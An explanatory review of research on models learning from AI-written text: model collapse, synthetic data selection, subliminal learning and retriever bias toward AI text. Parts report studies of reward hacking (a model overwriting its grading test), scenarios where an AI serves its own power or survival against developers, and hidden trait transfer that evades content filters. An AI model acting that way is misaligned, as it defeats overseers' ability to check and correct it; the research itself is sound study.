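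The same problem occurs within single papers. In the Gaussian theorem by Shumailov and colleagues, the expected distance between the original curve and the fitted one grows without limit while the fitted curve narrows. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the mean drifts a little with every fit, not because the curve narrows, as a reader could easily assume. They also argue that the language-model experiment doesn't show collapse under the definitions based on endlessly growing error or lost rare cases. It does meet the definition based on invented material, since later generations produced text that the original model never would have.

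Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that several of the most widely discussed scenarios are easy to avoid. Many of the early experiments deleted all earlier data after each generation, whereas developers have kept adding data. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. Schaeffer and Koyejo, two of the position paper's four authors, had also worked on the accumulation paper, so the position paper isn't an independent endorsement of that work.

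The early claim that the damage is irreversible also holds only for a chain of models that has lost the original data. A developer who has kept older data can train a new model on it, and Common Crawl still offers snapshots from long before ChatGPT.

### When many models learn from one another

Most of this research follows a single model that trains on its own output, but on the web, text from many models ends up in the training data of many others. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this situation as a directed graph, where each point is a model or a source of real data, and an arrow from A to B means that B trains on text from A. All the models retrain in rounds.

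One test for collapse compares each model's error with the error it would have if it had trained on the same amount of real data. A model collapses if the ratio between the two grows without limit as the rounds of training continue. This test is stricter than checking whether performance gets a little worse, but it doesn't show how soon the damage becomes noticeable.

A source is stable if no arrows lead into it. It can be a collection of human data or a model that never retrains. A retraining model collapses if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. Every model that receives text from such a model, directly or through other models, also collapses. The remaining models do not collapse.

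Wu and colleagues illustrate the rule with six models:

| Model | Trains on text from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; never retrains | Stable source |
| 2 | Nothing; never retrains | Stable source |
| 3 | Models 1 and 2 | Does not collapse |
| 4 | Itself | Collapses |
| 5 | Models 2 and 4 | Collapses |
| 6 | Model 3 | Does not collapse |

The share of AI-written text in a model's training data doesn't by itself determine whether the model collapses. Model 6 trains only on AI-written text and doesn't collapse, while model 5 collapses despite having access to a stable source.

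A rough calculation shows why. Suppose models 1 and 2 are collections of human text, all the other models fit a linear regression on equal amounts of data, and training on human text alone gives an error of 1. Model 3 then has an error of 1. Model 6 has this error plus 1 from its own fitting, for a total of 2. The total stays at 2 because model 3 doesn't get worse. This agrees with an earlier result described in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), that estimating from a fitted model's output doubles the variance compared with estimating from real data.

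Model 4's squared error starts at 1 and grows by 1 every round, because nothing pulls the model back towards the truth. If model 5 takes 10 per cent of its data from model 4, it inherits a tenth of model 4's deviation, and therefore a hundredth of its squared error. Model 5's squared error is then about 1.1 in round 10, 2 in round 100 and 101 in round 10,000. The human text from model 2 slows this growth but can't stop it.

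A small amount of human text in model 4's training data would keep model 5's error lower in the long run than a large amount given only to model 5. If 10 per cent of model 4's data came from people and the rest from model 4 itself, model 4's error would settle at about 5.3 and model 5's at about 1.05.

One new training link between models can change the result for a whole network. In another example from Wu and colleagues, several models learn from a model that never retrains, and none of them collapses. If that model starts to train on text from one of its students, it stops being a stable source. The two models then train on each other's text without any human data, and every retraining model in the network collapses.

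### What the graph means for the web

Large crawls normally include human-written pages along with AI-written ones, so models trained on them have a path from a stable source. Under the theorem, no model would collapse if every model had such a path. But if even one group of models keeps retraining only on its own output, and publishes enough text to remain a fixed share of every other model's data, all the other models eventually collapse.

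A small share of AI-written text would take a very long time to cause a noticeable effect. In the calculation above, if model 5 took 0.1 per cent of its data from model 4 instead of 10 per cent, the extra error after 100 rounds would be 0.0001. Nobody has run 100 generations of large language models, and developers would probably notice that model 4 had deteriorated and stop using it.

The theorem also depends on conditions that real training doesn't meet exactly. All the models must be trying to learn the same thing, the arrows in the graph must stay fixed, and the amount of data per round can't grow too quickly. Models must also perform similarly when they train on real data. Otherwise a model can collapse because it learns from a much weaker one, whatever the shape of the graph. Wu and colleagues extend the proof from linear regression to a broad class of statistical models, but their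 experiments use simulated data and two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Neither the proof nor the experiments show how fast a language model trained on web data would deteriorate.

### More accurate and more alike

Models can also become more similar without collapsing. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu and colleagues, 2025) finds that training on other models' text can make models more alike, though it can also teach a model about concepts that were missing from its own data.

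Both effects can come from averaging. Suppose one model overstates the battery life of a pair of headphones by four hours and another understates it by two. If each trains on an equal mix of both models' answers, both end up overstating it by about one hour. Both are now closer to the truth, but a shopper who asks both no longer sees a disagreement that might have prompted them to check.

According to Wu and colleagues, Vu and colleagues studied linear regression in a network where every model learns from all the others. Wu and colleagues' graph covers less regular networks, but it measures only how far each model is from the truth. Two models could do well on that measure and still make the same mistakes. Vu and colleagues also assume that all new data in each update is synthetic, although developers can reuse their original data. On the web, new human writing would probably slow any convergence.

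Some researchers worry that this would narrow the range of ideas available to people. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) defines knowledge collapse as "the continuous narrowing down of ideas" and notes that recent work predicts model collapse will lead to it. Vu and colleagues cite a study that found that many language models produce similar creative output, which suggests that some convergence may already have happened. But shared human training data or similar fine-tuning methods could also explain the similarity.

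### Why selected text can help

Developers deliberately train on synthetic data, as OpenAI did when it used GPT-5.4 to generate data for GPT-5.5. This is consistent with the collapse experiments, because a developer can choose which synthetic data to keep.

Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of maths questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of the correct answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. For every 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 correct and 8 wrong. If a new model is trained on the accepted answers, 87 per cent of its training examples are correct, compared with 60 per cent without the checker. The improvement comes from the checker, which adds information that was not in the generated text.

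*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the selection of training data over several generations. In each round, a model generated new questions, and the researchers chose some for training. A stronger model then checked and standardised the answers. The researchers added the new examples to all the earlier ones and fine-tuned the same base model on the whole set.

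Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved at some of its stronger skills, including questions about data and money, after training on accumulated synthetic maths problems, but it got worse at weaker skills such as algebra and scheduling. This effect has been called a polarisation of competence. A likely cause is that a model writing its own exercises produces too many of the kind it already handles well.

Their method, KITE, instead aims the data at the model's weaknesses. It estimates which skills a model lacks from the pattern of its mistakes and has the model write questions that need those skills. It then samples several answers to each question and keeps the questions on which the plausible answers disagree moderately. If all the answers agree, the question is probably too easy or the model is confidently wrong. If they differ too widely, the question may be beyond what fine-tuning can teach.

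On four reasoning benchmarks, KITE raised the average score of Qwen-3-4B-Instruct from 71.1 to 72.9 per cent. Training on human-written data gave 71.9 per cent, and Self-Instruct, a less targeted way to generate data, gave 71.5 per cent. The differences are small, but the order was similar for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Every method used the same answer checker, so the comparison shows the benefit of choosing better questions but not the benefit of checking answers. The comparison also covers only fine-tuning on problems with verifiable answers, which is easier to control than pretraining on web pages.

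Selection can harm the model if the checker uses the wrong criterion. A checker that rejects unusual answers along with wrong ones would remove rare cases faster than random sampling does. A checker that favors fluent writing would accept a well-written mistake.

AI-written web pages have usually gone through some selection before being published. But a site owner may choose the draft that reads best or attracts the most visitors, which wouldn't catch factual errors such as an invented battery life of 47 hours. Crawl filters don't check facts either. AI-written pages from a crawl may therefore have been checked much less than synthetic data that a developer makes for training.

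### What the experiments have not tested

These experiments don't show whether AI-written pages have made a deployed language model worse. The accumulation experiments trained language models from scratch only up to 125 million parameters, using children's stories. The experiments with larger models used fine-tuning. None of the experiments followed a commercial model through several generations of pretraining on the changing web.

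Comparing old and new commercial models can't show whether training on AI-written text makes models worse. Developers change model size, training method and data at the same time, so a new model can be better overall even if AI-written pages made it worse than it would otherwise have been.

A direct test would take two copies of the same web crawl, remove as many AI-written pages as possible from one, and remove an equal amount of comparable human-written text from the other so that both contain the same amount of data. It would then train otherwise identical models on the two copies. Errors in detecting AI-written text would make the comparison less precise. The test would also cover only one generation of models, while much of the theory concerns errors that build up over many generations.

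Schaeffer and colleagues note that invented facts could be especially damaging for search companies, while the loss of rare cases could harm marginalised groups more than others. A test of whether training on AI-written text makes a model worse would therefore have to include obscure facts, minority dialects and unusual problems. A model could get worse at all three while its average benchmark score stayed the same, because rare cases make up so little of the average.

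## What else does a model pick up from another model's text?

Training on another model's text can change a model's behavior as well as its accuracy. Some changes come from content a reader could notice, such as a story about a scheming AI or a chat in which the assistant calls itself ChatGPT. Others come from statistical patterns in text that seems unrelated to the trait the model acquires. Researchers have demonstrated both in experiments, mostly with data far more concentrated than a web crawl.

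### Documents about how AI behaves

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested whether documents claiming that a model cheats make it cheat more. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task while defeating its purpose. One set described a fictional Claude that often does this, and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour, and both used the related vocabulary about equally often, so a difference in effect should come from the claims about Claude.

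The team trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other. One test task asked for a highly persuasive phone review, and the researchers counted exaggerating the phone's features or playing down reported problems as reward hacking. The XL model in Anthropic's internal series hacked in 4.7 per cent of cases before this training, 9.1 per cent after the first set and 3.5 per cent after the second. A Claude Haiku model went from 4.1 per cent to 7.2 per cent after the first set and 2.9 per cent after the second. Two other models only partly followed this pattern, as one didn't hack more after the first set and the other didn't hack less after the second.

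Most of the harm disappeared in post-training, the later stages when a developer teaches a model to act as an assistant. Before realistic post-training, the Haiku model trained on the first set of documents tried to overwrite the test that graded its code in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent without the documents. Afterwards the rate was at or near zero. Small changes in reward hacking and political flattery survived some versions of post-training. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and name the amount of text as a key limitation. Each model trained three times on at least 92 million tokens about this one subject.

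In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used language models to generate almost 15 million documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts well or badly. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The team then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. The generated documents covered some of the scenarios but not others.

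| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good ones affected scenarios that the documents didn't cover. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one at this stage, so training on stories about dangerous AI doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous.

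The web is unlikely to match that one per cent by accident, because the documents were so narrowly aimed. Five billion tokens spread over 2,671 scenarios is almost 1.9 million tokens for each scenario in the test. The result for web text with AI discussion removed is closer to real conditions, because it concerns what was already in the crawl. It suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes a model choose badly somewhat more often. However, Tice and colleagues filtered by subject, not by author, and their blocked terms included fictional machines such as HAL 9000, which people invented. Neither they nor Hu and colleagues compared AI-written documents with human-written ones that make the same claims, so the experiments show that a model can learn conduct from descriptions of AI, but not that it matters who wrote them. Both studies also have gaps that limit forecasts for commercial models.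 Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, on a small scale, and measured choices between two written options instead of actions.

A model's descriptions of itself can have a similar effect. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on the copy's answers to questions about itself. The original became misaligned too, at a slightly higher rate than the copy, while answers from an unaltered GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. The claims in the answers may be part of the cause, but the researchers also point to hidden signals of the kind described below, which pass most easily between copies of one model.

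### Models that name the wrong maker

A language model can't look up who made it. Developers usually put their name in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) or train the model on chats that contain it. Otherwise, the model gives whichever name its training made most probable, which is sometimes a competitor's.

*Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from a different developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misstated their origin under adversarial prompts mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Just Ask* takes its result as a sign that text from the prominent laboratories dominates fine-tuning data. That would fit distillation, since a fine-tuning set built from ChatGPT's replies could include many that name the assistant and its maker. Because fine-tuning comes late in training, even a small set could outweigh a great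 deal of web text.

But these companies are also the ones people write about most. News stories, tutorials and forum posts link the words "AI assistant" to ChatGPT and OpenAI, and published chats do so in the first person. Some models in *Just Ask* named different makers depending on the prompt, which doesn't suggest a single teacher. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists older cases that suggest different causes. Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, so the language of the surrounding text seems to have mattered. GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3, which can happen without outside influence, because text from before GPT-4's release could only describe its predecessors. When Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, sent a user to an OpenAI developer page, iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed a common dataset.

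A model giving the wrong name for itself is therefore good evidence that its training data included text by or about another model, but it doesn't show much about how that text got there. Only the developer could search the fine-tuning set for the name and retrain the model without those examples.

### Different models with the same answer

Similar answers, such as the creative output Vu and colleagues mention, are even harder to interpret, because people have written down the same facts, proverbs and plots thousands of times. If two models both name Paris as the capital of France, that is no reason to suspect that one learned from the other.

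Shared mistakes seem to be stronger evidence of influence, but models can also make the same mistake independently. Suppose a question has ten plausible wrong answers. If two unconnected models are equally likely to choose any of them, they will agree 10 per cent of the time when both are wrong. If one of the ten is a popular misconception that accounts for 70 per cent of each model's errors, they will agree about half the time. To show influence, researchers need an error that people had no reason to make before a model made it. Even then, as with the 47-hour battery life, two models may have made the same guess. Distillation, AI-written web pages and shared human sources can all produce agreement, and researchers can't tell these causes apart from a similarity score alone.

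### A preference hidden in numbers

The text itself can look completely innocent. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's preference for an animal by training on lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

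1. They gave a model, the teacher, a system prompt that told it to love a certain animal and think about it all the time.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers, and collected 30,000 replies.
3. They discarded replies that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these replies without the system prompt. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher that had no such prompt.
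5. They asked both students neutral questions about their favourite animal and compared how often each named the teacher's.

The effect can be very large. In a test using politicians instead of animals, with students based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the student of a Trump-loving teacher named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student. Yet a simple classifier could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1.

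The effect is also inconsistent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a smaller effect in Google's Gemma and almost none in the French model Ministral. When the teacher favored elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students named that animal less often than the control did.

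A student model may also pick up a subject from its teacher without the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher that was told to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 per cent of their answers, compared with 42 per cent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 per cent for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers if the teacher loved it and in 3 per cent if the teacher hated it.

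### Why the same starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why numbers can carry a trait between copies of one model. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher and learns to imitate the teacher's outputs moves in a direction aligned with the teacher.

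A simplified version needs only a few lines. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

η JᵀJΔ

To see how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

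Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore pulls the student towards the weights that produce the love of cats. A student with different starting weights has a different table, K, so the trait's contribution becomes η (KΔ) · (JΔ), which can be positive or negative, and the pull is no longer guaranteed.

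The theorem shows that a common starting point is sufficient for transfer under its conditions, but not that it is necessary. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, transfer between independently trained models failed, which suggested that a common starting point might be necessary. Tang and colleagues retested this with many small open models that differed in known ways. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how far the student exceeded its matching control in those runs.

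| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The team's statistical tests rule out chance as the explanation for transfer between different models, but the transfer is usually weak. The strongest cases between different Pythia models often came after the student had been trained for so long that its general language ability was damaged.

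Tang and colleagues got more consistent results when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. That method worked in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But it requires direct access to the teacher, and a web page contains only the tokens the teacher chose.

### A steering direction or a training artefact?

Two papers from 2026 offer explanations that seem to conflict. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts these activations in a fairly constant direction, called a steering vector. When the team removed this direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the prompt and added the direction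 to the teacher's activations instead, the student still picked up the trait from the numbers. The students had learned a closely aligned direction, and undoing their change along that direction removed more than half of the effect.

This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to Qwen never made it name the animal, and none of these preferences passed to a student. The account could also explain why transfer between model families is weak, since different models represent the same concept along different directions. Steering the open model OLMo with its own directions made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

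Nief and colleagues instead attribute the transfer to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that needs less computing power. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables, whose size, or rank, limits how complex the correction can be. In their tests, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. A Qwen student trained under its default system prompt named the wolf in about 50 per cent of answers with that prompt and 13 per cent without it.

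Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the part about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When each rank had a suitable rate, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights fine-tuned. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 different sequences, but repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. They argue that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the sequences, while limiting the student or enlarging the dataset favours a simpler solution,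 which here includes the trait.

LoRA thus makes subliminal learning easier but isn't necessary for it, as Tang and colleagues confirm by fully fine-tuning a Pythia model. The finding about context still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their students under the same default system prompt as in training and so didn't show that the trait survives a change of prompt. The evidence about LoRA from both sides also doesn't contradict the steering account, which describes what the student learns, not how much data it needs.

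### Related traits, and text that only seems neutral

A student model can pick up a different trait from the one its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training on one teacher's output changed a student's probabilities for 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. Training on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred.

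That figure makes the effect sound less specific than it is. If the gains were random, one of the 29 other answers would come out ahead in about 870 of 900 cases, and the teacher's trait in only about 30. The trait came first in roughly a quarter of cases, and the gains among other answers were concentrated in related ones. Still, someone who tested the student only for emerald could miss the change.

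The groups of related traits were broadly similar in five models from different families, with correlations of 0.72 for cities, 0.46 for animals and 0.59 for colours. Every student in these experiments learned from a copy of itself, so the similarity must have existed before that training. The simplest explanation is that all five had learned the same associations from human writing, for example that emerald is a kind of green. Models can therefore have much in common without copying one another.

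The distinction between visible and hidden content is less clear in ordinary prose. In an experiment known as phantom transfer, Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model that favored something, such as the United Kingdom, answer everyday requests. They removed every answer in which a language model, told what to look for, found even a subtle sign of the preference. Student models from other families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers. Feng and colleagues report that later work found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text, and that both people and language models could often identify it. Transfer between families may therefore depend on meaning that the filter missed.

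A preference can pass through text that the teacher didn't write. In a method called logit-linear selection, a model scores pairs of existing answers by how much more it favours the better-rated answer when given the prompt "You really love owls". A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs develops a preference for owls. Feng and colleagues reproduced this with answers from the forum network Stack Exchange. This matters for web data because developers also use models to choose which pages to keep.

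### One teacher compared with a whole web

A web crawl lacks almost all the conditions that made transfer strong in these experiments. The student in the classic experiment starts as a copy of its teacher and trains only on that teacher's output. A model in pretraining starts from random weights, and its data mixes human writing with text from many models. Users prompted those models in many different ways and often edited the text. Tang and colleagues also found that the ability to acquire a trait develops late in pretraining. A copy of Pythia-160M taken after 85,000 of its 143,000 pretraining steps learned little from any teacher's numbers.

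There would be enough text. If one popular model had written 2 per cent of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, its share would be 200 billion tokens, thousands of times more than Feng and colleagues' 500,000 lists of numbers. But the student would also learn from the other 98 per cent, which would push its training in other directions. Preferences that came from individual users' prompts would mostly differ from page to page, so no single one would dominate. A habit that the popular model shows under every prompt would appear in all its pages and would not average out. Many such habits, like a favourite phrase, are visible in the text, so a new model could learn them without any hidden signal.

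In mixed web text, models are more likely to influence one another through readable content than through hidden patterns. A model from any family can understand a claim about how AI behaves or a chat that names OpenAI, but a pattern in the choice of numbers works best on a near-copy of the model that produced it. Subliminal learning is a more realistic concern in distillation from a single teacher, especially if teacher and student come from the same pretrained model. GPT-5.5 learned partly from GPT-5.4's output, but it isn't clear from OpenAI's disclosure whether the two had the same starting weights.

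## Do AI systems favour text written by AI?

A web page can influence a search assistant's answer only if the retriever finds it and the model uses it. In laboratory tests, many retrievers rank AI-written passages slightly above human-written ones with the same meaning. Language models also tend to choose a product more often when a model has written its description. The size of this preference depends on how developers trained the retriever and on what the model has to choose. A system may also rank an AI-written text highly because the text answers the question better or because the system's own model wrote it, so a high ranking alone doesn't show a general preference for AI writing.

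### How a retriever compares texts

A neural retriever turns the query and each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. It scores a passage by multiplying each number in the query's list by the corresponding number in the passage's list and adding the results. An older method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight.

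Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for the topic and one for how smoothly the text reads. A query about battery life is (4, 1), a human-written passage is (5, 1), and an AI rewrite of it is (5, 3). The human passage scores 4 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 21 and the rewrite scores 4 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 23, although both match the topic equally well. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such neat meanings, but style can affect the score in the same way.

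Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) named this effect source bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They took two human-written collections, one of scientific abstracts and one of Wikipedia passages, and had Meta's Llama 2 rewrite every text. They then ran queries on the originals and rewrites mixed together. On the scientific queries, the retriever ANCE put a relevant rewrite first 24.7 per cent of the time and a relevant original 15.3 per cent. All four neural retrievers they tested favoured the rewrites in both collections. BM25 favoured the originals, by 26.7 to 21.0 per cent on the scientific queries, though the two sources tied when ChatGPT did the rewriting. The neural ranker monoT5 had the largest gap, putting a rewrite first twice as often as an original.

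The rewrites don't seem to have been better than the originals. Annotators who didn't know the sources compared 50 pairs from each collection and judged the two texts equal in quality in 86 per cent of pairs from one collection and 90 per cent from the other. This is a modest check, because the annotators were the researchers and their colleagues.

### Training on relevance labels

The developers of the four retrievers had also fine-tuned all of them on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the original result and then tested a version of one retriever, Contriever, from before this fine-tuning. On the scientific queries, the earlier version put the human text first in 27.7 per cent of cases and the AI text in 22.7 per cent. After fine-tuning,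 the figures were 24.0 and 31.0 per cent.

The training text also affected which version ranked first. When Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned the early Contriever on human-written Wikipedia passages, it ranked the human version first almost three times as often as the AI version. Fine-tuning on AI rewrites of those passages reversed the preference. Their results for other retrievers are less reliable, because the MS MARCO training seems to have damaged some of them. One ranked a relevant scientific text first for 46 per cent of queries before the training and about 10 per cent afterwards.

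A larger test supports the link between training and a preference for AI text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every dataset, usually by a statistically significant margin. The paper measured preference as the human share of the top five results minus the AI share, giving more weight to higher positions. Typical averages were around −0.1, or a weighted split of 55 per cent AI and 45 per cent human.

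Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned three retrievers that had been trained without relevance labels. These retrievers favoured AI text in 16 of 42 combinations of retriever and dataset before fine-tuning, and in 38 afterwards. Some of the strongest initial preferences for AI text became weaker, so fine-tuning seems to move retrievers towards a moderate preference for AI text, whether they started below or above it.

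Five general-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. GTE favoured AI text on 13 of the 14 datasets and BCE favoured human text on 12. The developer of a search assistant could therefore unintentionally reverse the bias by switching embedding models.

### A shortcut learned from human choices

Retrievers usually learn by contrast. For each query, training raises the score of a passage that people marked as relevant and lowers the scores of other passages. Huang and colleagues found that the marked passages in MS MARCO were more predictable to a language model than the rest and used slightly rarer words. AI rewrites differed from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to reward these features will then also reward AI text. They describe the learned score as approximately:

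score = match in meaning + effect of surface features

To test this, they trained retrievers to give low scores to different sets of passages. When people had marked all of those passages as relevant to other queries, fluency no longer distinguished good examples from bad, and the average preference for AI text was only 0.023. The average was 0.097 when the set also included one passage per query from the wider collection. However, the less biased retriever was worse at finding relevant passages.

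The bias can also be reduced after training. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between the embeddings of AI rewrites and their human originals, then removed that direction from every passage's embedding. In the example with two numbers, this would delete the second number and leave both passages with a score of 20. Across five datasets, the correction removed about 90 per cent of ANCE's average bias but only about a third of the bias in two other retrievers. It also mostly worked on rewrites by a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor to the bias, but not the only cause.

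### The dispute over predictable text

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, had proposed a more specific cause, the low perplexity (high predictability) of AI-written text. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

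They then estimated how much perplexity itself changes the score. For this they assumed that whether a person or a model wrote a text can affect its score only through perplexity. Lower perplexity significantly raised the score in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. But with only two kinds of author, their method comes down to a ratio:

effect of perplexity = (AI score − human score) / (AI perplexity − human perplexity)

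All four terms in the ratio are averages, so if AI text scored higher because it used clearer words, the ratio would still count the whole advantage as an effect of perplexity.

Xion and Nejdl compared each human text with its rewrite. If predictability drove the ranking, the more predictable text in a pair should usually score higher. On the scientific texts, it scored higher in only 42.2 per cent of pairs with Contriever and 46.1 per cent with the version fine-tuned on MS MARCO. To measure predictability, they attached the word-predicting part of another model, BERT, to the retriever. That part had not been trained with the fine-tuned retriever, so the measurements may be noisy.

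Huang and colleagues' figures suggest that perplexity has a small effect on the score. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and the score ranged from −0.021 to −0.033, which accounts for at most about a tenth of one per cent of the variation. Most of those documents differed in topic, which matters far more. But when two versions of the same passage are ranked, even a small effect can decide which comes first.

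Any such advantage is hard to see in live search. In the counts described earlier, AI-written pages tended to rank slightly lower than others on both Bing and Google. This does not rule out a preference for AI-written text, because those pages are not faithful copies of good human pages and commercial engines can use signals other than the text.

### When a model chooses between two descriptions

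After retrieval, the language model also selects among items when it recommends a product or decides which source to use. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average, language models chose items with AI-written descriptions more often than people did. An earlier version, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), gives detailed results for 109 products and 100 scientific papers.

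For the products, GPT-4 reduced each seller's description to a list of features, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a new description from the list. For the papers, the models wrote a new abstract from the full text without seeing the original abstract. The same model or a different one then compared the original and new texts for each item and had to choose which product to recommend to a client or which paper to include in a literature review. Research assistants made similar comparisons without knowing which texts were written by AI.

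The table shows how often each chose the AI-written version, leaving out invalid answers and cases where the assistants had no preference.

| Who chose | Product text by GPT-4 | Product text by GPT-3.5 | Abstract by GPT-4 | Abstract by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 62% | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 74% | 70% | 52% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95% | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 53% | 52% | 52% | 50% |
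| Research assistants | 30% | 34% | 65% | 53% |

The product results are the clearest evidence of a preference that people don't share. The human assistants mostly chose the sellers' own descriptions, while most of the models chose GPT-4's. Early tests had produced overstated descriptions, so the models may have been responding to stronger claims. But GPT-4's choices hardly changed (87 per cent) when the descriptions were written with a second prompt that didn't ask for an attractive text. For abstracts, the assistants, like the models, preferred GPT-4's version, so much of the models' preference there may reflect better writing.

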